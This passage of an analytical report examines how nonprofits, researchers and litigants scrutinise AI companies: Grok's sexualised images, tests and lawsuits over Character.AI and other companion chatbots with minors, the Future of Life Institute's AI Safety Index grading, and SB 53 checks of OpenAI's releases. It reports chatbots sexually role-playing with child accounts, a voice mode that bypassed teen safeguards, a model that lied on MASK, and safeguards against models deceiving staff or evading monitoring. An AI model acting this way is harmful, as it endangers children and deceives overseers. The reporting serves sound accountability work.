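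Other organisations reported that the problem persisted. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, another charity, found that Grok was still producing banned content in September. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even when the user said that the people pictured had not consented.

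An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make it look as though a real person is undressed, began to apply in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. Her objection is strong for X itself, where the DSA plainly applies. It is weaker for Grok's separate website and app, which AI Forensics said in January fell outside the DSA. The group warned that harmful features could stay available there while regulators pressed X. Britain has a similar gap, and in February Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of its powers over AI chatbots. If enforced, a ban that covers the AI tool wherever people use it could close the gap in Europe.

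### Access to data and the pressure on CCDH

All three estimates depended on collecting large numbers of posts from X, and companies often forbid this in their terms of use. The DSA gives researchers some protection by requiring very large platforms to let qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. Researchers can request data that the public cannot see only if a national regulator has vetted them for a particular project. In principle, a vetted researcher could ask X for the users' requests and the original photographs that CCDH lacked.

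In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked his own organisation, the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, from researching sexualised images. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

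X had already sued CCDH in 2023 over a study that found that hate speech on the platform had increased since Musk bought it. X argued that CCDH had collected the data unlawfully and had driven advertisers away with misleading claims. CCDH answered that X was trying to silence a critic. A US federal judge agreed with CCDH and dismissed the case in 2024, but X's appeal was still pending in January 2026. A nonprofit has to spend money and time defending even a case that fails, and responding to subpoenas like those OpenAI has served on some of its critics.

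On 23 December 2025, about a week before the surge of Grok images, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions they disliked. Officials pointed to a CCDH report that had urged platforms to remove twelve prominent opponents of vaccines, and to leaked documents in which the group listed "kill Musk's Twitter" among its priorities. Ahmed, a British citizen and permanent US resident, sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for lawful speech. A judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him. In *Saturday Rewind*, an account sympathetic to Ahmed, Klasfeld (2026) also attributes the sanction to Ahmed's criticism of Musk.

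The leaked documents are a fair reason to check CCDH's work carefully, since a group that wants to damage a company has a motive to choose the broadest definition, but they do not make the Grok figures wrong. CCDH published its definition and counts, and the *Times*, using a different collection of images, also reached a total in the millions. The visa bans threaten Ahmed personally and give other researchers who are not US citizens a reason to hesitate before studying an American platform. In September 2026, CCDH said that the US government was increasing its efforts to penalise him.

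## Companion chatbots and minors: product ratings and lawsuits

Conversations with a companion chatbot can normally be read only by the user and the company, unlike the pictures Grok posted in public, which outsiders could collect and count. Some civil society groups therefore pose as teenagers and record what the chatbots write. Others help bereaved parents sue, which can force a company to hand over its records.

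A companion chatbot is an AI system designed mainly to meet a user's social needs, for example as a friend, a romantic partner or a character in a story. It uses human-like language about feelings and carries a "relationship" over from one conversation to the next. Character.AI, one of the most popular, lets anyone create a character or talk to characters made by other users. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021. It had over 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Nonprofits reported risks to minors that include sexual role-play, encouragement of self-harm, dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence.

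### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit best known for its age ratings of films and games for parents. Its funding comes from donations, foundation grants and fees from companies that license its reviews. In April 2025 it released assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion chatbots, and concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 should use them.

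Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes the Character.AI test. Its reviewers worked with two doctors from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation. Using accounts modelled on teenagers and on adults, they tried to elicit harms from a list based on academic research: sexual misconduct and violence, manipulation, misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm. They rated Character.AI's risk "unacceptable" on three of eight principles (child safety, effectiveness and support for human connection), "high" on four and "moderate" on one. They based the overall rating of "unacceptable" on judgement rather than a count of bad replies. This rating means that harm is too likely and its consequences too severe, according to the California School Boards Association's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’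 mental health*.

Character.AI refused many of the prompts from teenage accounts, but the testers still obtained sexual conversations and dangerous advice. For some testers, speaking instead of typing seemed to switch off the safeguards on teenage accounts. In one spoken conversation, a character engaged in sexual role-play after the tester had given an age of 14. The voice mode finding was the most useful because it was specific enough for a company to reproduce and fix.

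The recommendation to keep all minors off companion chatbots has a weaker basis. Part of the evidence came from lawsuits, and the assessment presented some of their allegations as fact before any court had ruled on them. It also set aside evidence of benefits. The Markup (2025) reports that the assessment called one study limited because its subjects had used Replika for only a month. That criticism is fair, but tests in which adults pose as teenagers cannot show long-term effects on children either. Nobody had measured how common the harm was, so the case for a ban depends mostly on how severe it could be.

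Common Sense Media then tested general-purpose chatbots, which many teenagers also use for company. In August, Common Sense Media (2025) said no one under 18 should use Meta AI. In November, Common Sense Media (2025) found ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers' mental health support, although they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide.

### What a count of harmful replies can show

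*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the nonprofit ParentsTogether Action with the campaign group Heat Initiative, counted 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of conversation with 50 Character.AI characters, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, 98 violence or self-harm, 58 risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech.

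Adult researchers posed as five fictional children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten chatbot characters that would appeal to a child of that age with those interests and that had at least 5,000 user interactions. They talked to every character for 15 minutes, then held longer conversations with the 26 that made original suggestions and asked questions.

This selection makes the rate hard to generalise. The first round took 12.5 hours, so about three-quarters of the total time went to the 26 most engaging characters. The researchers also sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. The 669 replies are far from independent, because once a role-play turns sexual, the next several replies will probably count as harmful too. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the 50 characters than to the 669 replies.

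Estimating how often real children have such conversations would require a random sample of minors' chats, which only the company holds. State attorneys general say more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's US accounts are registered to minors, according to News 12's *States warn Character.AI auction could expose sensitive chats involving children* (2026). The ParentsTogether test is compatible with one in a hundred of those accounts receiving sexual messages, or about 21,000 accounts, and also with one in three, or about 700,000.

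The ParentsTogether tests are evidence against the claim that Character.AI's safeguards worked. The company had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024. The researchers registered every account as a child's and stated the child's age early in each conversation, yet the chatbots still gave harmful replies. ParentsTogether published the transcripts, so readers who doubt its definition of harm can apply their own.

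Short tests can also miss faults. In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) reported that safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Two of the characters it tested eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision.

### What the lawsuits brought out

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the case with a private law firm, describes it on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product, so the case focused on the company's design choices rather than any single message. On 21 May 2025 the court declined to dismiss the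 case. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, that moved it into discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records.

The Tech Justice Law Project also took part in a suit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. The parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son before he died by suicide. *This proposed California ballot initiative aims to protect children* lists his death among the events that increased public concern about children and AI.

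Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that, through her lawsuit, she learned her son had made further statements in the minutes before he died. No outside test could have found them, because tests show what a chatbot might write to a child, not what it wrote to her son. Disclosure in court did not make the messages public, however. Garcia's lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to.

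Records can also show what a company knew. Common Sense Media's testers could establish that Meta's chatbots behaved badly with teenage accounts, but not whether anyone at Meta had expected it. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal emails and messages through discovery. They indicate that Meta's safety staff had warned that companions were capable of sexual interactions and that Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors anyway, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The government of British Columbia also had to sue OpenAI to obtain the ChatGPT logs of a teenager who had carried out a mass shooting, which the company had at first refused to share, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026).

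JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that holding AI companies liable without proof of fault could discourage systems that do more good than harm. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Garcia's case was over by October. It did not resolve the question of liability without fault, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. The public did not see the evidence that a trial would have presented.

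### Which changes followed from this work

The influence on state attorneys general is the best documented. In August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions warned AI companies in a letter sent through the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) that they would use all their powers to protect children. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* reports that the letter referred to the families' lawsuits. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states investigated Character.AI after Garcia's suit and found possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law.

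Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Its complaint cites Common Sense Media's rating as the source for some of its central allegations, including sexual advances to children and the trivialising of self-harm, and quotes the finding about voice mode. The citations show that the state's lawyers found the rating useful, but Kentucky might well have sued without it. The private firm representing the state had already played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The rating also relied partly on families' lawsuits, so anyone who treats the rating, the suits and the complaint as independent evidence will count some allegations more than once.

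It is harder to establish what led Character.AI to impose its own restriction. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, which was much of what Common Sense Media had recommended six months earlier. The company gave regulators' questions as one reason, according to Fortune (2025). Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed to research on chatbots' psychological effects, as Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reports. A company that is defending lawsuits has good reason to deny that they forced it to act. The lawsuits most likely influenced the decision partly by prompting the regulators' questions, which the company did acknowledge. Kentucky alleges that a child could get past the restriction with a false birth date.

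In other cases, timing is almost the only evidence that lawsuits or product ratings had an effect, and timing alone doesn't show that they did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, in September 2025, after the first suits and ratings. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the same month, soon after the Raines sued.

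California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. While SB 243 was still a bill, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that its proposals included regular audits and reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Newsom vetoed a different bill with stronger protections for children, which Common Sense Media had co-sponsored.

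### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings list legal costs as a contributing cause but describe a business that was unsustainable even without them. The lawsuits probably hastened the company's collapse, but it was already running out of money.

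The bankruptcy put users' private conversations up for sale. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect those conversations. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that their notice quoted a test by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, in which a character posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." On 20 November the states went further and asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on that data, from the sale.

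The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The new owner will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The states' objections may have helped secure that term, although the company doesn't say so.

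The sale includes the AI models. Jones argues that deleting children's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and notes that the FTC has made other companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The states also warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors. The court scheduled hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

### Common Sense Media's alliance with OpenAI

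After Newsom's veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure to let California voters adopt protections. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, proposed a rival measure. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was still the campaign committee's only funder in April, according to the encyclopedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

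The argument for the deal is that it won large concessions from OpenAI. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's own measure had largely repeated existing law. The joint text, which Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote, would require companies to estimate users' ages, prevent simulated romance with minors and stop advertising aimed at children. It would also require independent child safety audits, with results sent to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Such audits could examine evidence that testers with teenage accounts never see. If the two measures had competed, with OpenAI funding its own, California might have ended up with the weaker one or neither.

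However, these gains were only in a draft and would protect nobody until it became law. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child safety groups called the draft's protections insufficient. The deal also created a conflict of interest, because Common Sense Media rates ChatGPT and its competitors and was now campaigning alongside OpenAI. OpenAI's pledge was for the campaign, not the ratings, but a harsh rating of ChatGPT could still have embarrassed an ally whose money the campaign needed. Google and Meta could reasonably ask whether Common Sense Media was treating them the same as OpenAI.

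Common Sense Media criticised OpenAI in its November 2025 assessment, which came before the deal, and in a report on the risks of ChatGPT and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the report, the group credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" on teenagers' safety but advised teenagers not to use it for companionship or mental health advice. These critical ratings make it unlikely that the group has simply gone easy on its partner, but a milder bias is still possible, because nobody knows what the ratings would have been without the alliance. A parent choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini would have more reason to trust the ratings if a group with no ties to either company repeated the tests on both.

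## Grading AI companies: the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index grades the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly from public documents. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a donation-funded nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The institute has published four editions since November 2024. In the latest, from July 2026, no company scored above a C+.

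### How the institute makes the index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral, from France. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- *Risk assessment* (6 indicators): how a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test them too.
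- *Current harms* (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, the company's response to serious incidents, and military use.
- *Safety frameworks* (4): the company's published rules for assessing severe risks and for what it will do at each level of risk.
- *Existential safety* (4): plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- *Governance and accountability* (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
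- *Information sharing* (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and positions on regulation.

The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it comes from company policies, research papers, news reports and system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about information that companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

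Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Five are professors who work on AI, and all seven volunteered, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, gave every company one letter grade per domain, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

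The six domains count equally, although they contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, one indicator in safety frameworks counts two and a half times as much as one in information sharing.

### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
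|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
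| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored worst on existential safety. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling much more capable AI, and had scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

In risk assessment, no company had run a human uplift trial on the model the index covered. Such a trial measures how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

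xAI failed on current harms partly because of the sexualised images that Grok made. In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a detailed description of how the models should behave.

### How the averages become letters

The institute uses the American grade scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six domain letters therefore average:

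(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The institute may calculate the overall score from unrounded domain averages and round them down for the table, which would explain the difference. A domain average of 2.65, for example, would appear as a C+ although it is almost a B-.

The other companies fit this explanation. All nine overall scores are higher than the average of the company's letter grades, by 0.06 (Google DeepMind) to 0.31 (Z.ai). This is weaker evidence for the lowest-scoring companies, because an F is worth 0 and any average above that adds to the gap under either kind of rounding. The overall grades are stronger evidence. Anthropic received a C+ although its 2.66 is much closer to a B-, and xAI received an F although its 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7). If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies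 would have had a higher overall grade.

The headline finding that no company scored above a C+ depends on a rounding convention and a gap of 0.04. Rounding down is legitimate, as many schools require a student to reach the threshold for a grade before awarding it. But the institute doesn't state the rule in its account of the grading, and readers who see only the letters can easily misjudge the differences. For example, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

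The report also gives OpenAI two different grades for the same score of 2.28, a C in the table and a C+ in the text beside it. Another passage gives the highest grade for existential safety as C-, but the highest in the table is D+. These look like editing errors and don't affect the scores, but most readers will remember the letter grades rather than the scores.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

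The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges in their safety frameworks to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that a company making such a pledge commits to stopping if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready.

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Binding commitments that had applied regardless of what its rivals did were replaced with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements according to competitors' behaviour. In June, both companies endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

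A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, which is a reasonable argument for a conditional pledge. The reviewers answered that if every company waits for the others, standards will fall to those of the least careful one. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

This finding is more reliable than most of the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a document, but the grades barely reflect it. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to B- in 2026, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Only five of the nine companies have published a framework, and the reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. It also provides for outside reviews, and these strengths may have outweighed the lost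 pledge. Without knowing how the reviewers weighted each factor, nobody can tell how much the retreat lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

### What a grade means

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little on safety or just discloses little of what it does. For example, it left spending on preventing model theft out of the index because companies rarely reveal it.

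A company's grades may depend partly on whether it answers the institute's survey. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance. Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025, and both of its grades rose. Other changes may have contributed, since Meta also had a fuller safety framework in 2026, and Z.ai's score fell although it answered both times. Still, a company can gain or lose marks by changing what it tells the institute, even if its practices stay the same.

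Penalising companies for silence is defensible when the purpose is accountability, because the public cannot rely on precautions it has never heard of. On this view, a low grade means that outsiders have little reason for confidence in the company, but no grade shows whether its models are safe or dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly tells business customers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

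The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential. That probably helps them be frank, but it hides how much they disagreed. A domain average of C could come from a panel that agreed on a C or from one split between Bs and Ds. Small panels also make scores unstable. If four people graded a domain and one raised a company's grade from C to B, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's score fell between the last two editions.

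Mistral, which came last, objected in the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers can run such a model themselves and add the safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once the weights are public. But open weights don't explain why Mistral has no whistleblowing policy, or why it lacks the safety framework it promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

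### Grading by a campaigning organisation

One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), so it is giving companies credit for joining its own campaign. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and a third covers their positions on AI safety laws, on which the institute also campaigns.

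If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, getting an A instead of an F on the statement would raise a company's domain score by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07. If Anthropic's leaders had signed, that could have lifted the company from 2.66 to 2.73, and from a C+ to a B-, but it would not have changed the order of the top four. Lower down, Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement and the company had answered the survey, while Alibaba had done neither. These figures are only illustrative, because reviewers gave one letter grade for the whole domain and may have ignored these indicators.

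The choice of reviewers raises a similar concern. The institute says it selected people without conflicts of interest, and none appears to have a financial stake in the results. But Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded a group called Evitable and initiated a well-known statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement. Reviewers who believe it is too early for anyone to build superintelligence are unlikely to give a good mark to a company's plan for building it. A panel with more sceptics of catastrophic risk might have graded existential safety quite differently.

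The best reply is that the institute publishes its evidence. Readers can see the definition of each indicator, the facts on each company and the full survey answers, including unflattering ones. OpenAI, for instance, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A critic who distrusts the panel can grade the companies from the same material and leave out the statement and the survey. Siding with the institute also didn't help Z.ai much, since it still got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety.

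This reply works for the evidence but not for the grades. Reviewers use their own judgment to turn the facts into letter grades, and the short comments the institute quotes show only part of their reasoning. The index would lose very little information and be easier to defend if the institute dropped the indicators tied to its own activities.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that researches AI risk management, makes its scoring easier to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a weight for each. They published each of the 780 scores with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that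 disputes its result can point to the exact line it thinks is wrong. Stanford's transparency index also gives a reason for each point, as in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. It also published its weights, including 27% for risk assessment and 21% for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The table compares the results for the five companies that all three scorecards cover.

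| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Practices, policies, incidents and public positions | Only the text of safety frameworks | Practices against catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

Meta's score depends heavily on what the grader assesses. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 5%, far behind Google DeepMind, while SaferAI placed it just ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework sets out more concrete threats and firmer commitments to monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Companies don't always follow their frameworks. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it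 had promised in its framework to share test results.

Percentages from different scorecards are not comparable. *AI Safety Policies*, an older scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. SaferAI's figures are low because it compares companies with what mature industries do after decades of practice. Its more useful result is the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion. That company would score 51%, while the median is 18%. This is good evidence that most companies could commit to much more, since each of those commitments already appears in some company's framework.

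All three scorecards rank Anthropic first, but they are not independent of one another. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's record of published research for its existential safety domain. SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and ranked that framework third of the 12.

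### Signs of change across four editions

The institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will put companies under pressure to do better. The first edition, in 2024, covered six companies. These are the overall scores since then, including those from the third edition and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for that summer:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
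|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

These scores are a poor measure of progress. Between the last two editions, the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and two reviewers left the panel while one joined. The researchers who repeated the *Gender Shades* test, by contrast, could use the same photographs on new software. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in under five months and then fell by more than half. Its safety practices are unlikely to have varied that much, so changes in the method or in the reviewers' judgement probably explain much of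 the difference.

Particular practices are more informative, and whistleblowing policies offer the strongest case that the index had an effect. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy. It did so after media reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so journalists deserve the credit. The institute had asked for this specific document, and within months Anthropic produced it. By December, Anthropic had given the institute details of its policy and promised to publish it soon, and by the next edition it had done so. But there were other pressures, including California's AI safety law, SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers. Google DeepMind shared details through the survey but had not published its full policy.

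In an interview for *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's new openness about whistleblowing as an example of improvement. He also pointed to the number of companies that answer the survey, and in 2026 he told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well be right, but he is not a neutral source. Answering the survey is also a weak sign of safer practice, especially as the index gives companies credit for it.

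The growth in published safety frameworks has more obvious causes than the index. Companies promised them at the Seoul summit, and the institute itself links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Some of the index's main recommendations have had little visible effect. Reviewers have repeatedly asked for measurable thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards, but in 2026 they found that companies still rarely had them. The four highest-scoring companies were also the four that reviewers criticised for retreating from their pledges to pause, so any pressure the grades created was not enough to hold them to those pledges.

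## Checking OpenAI's releases against California's safety law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its safety pledges may also be breaking the law. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, has accused OpenAI of violating the law in four releases. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, but SB 53 is not one of the two laws cited on the front page of the complaint.

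### What the law requires

SB 53's framework requirement applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). Each company's framework must describe how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic" risks and how it protects its models from theft. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

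The company decides what goes in its framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company must then follow those rules and may not mislead the public about whether it does. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

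California's safety law gives outsiders an unusually clear standard for judging compliance. They can compare the commitments in a company's public framework with the actions it reports in each public system card.

The comparison is easiest when the promise contains a number. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's findings on several companies, xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Readers can dispute that excuse, but the score was clearly over the limit. OpenAI's promises mostly don't contain numbers, so the arguments have been about how to interpret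 their wording.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was this capable.

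OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to secure a model with a High cyber rating against theft and, for external release, to guard against misuse by customers. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment. These protect against harm that the model itself might cause, for example by deceiving staff or getting around its monitoring.

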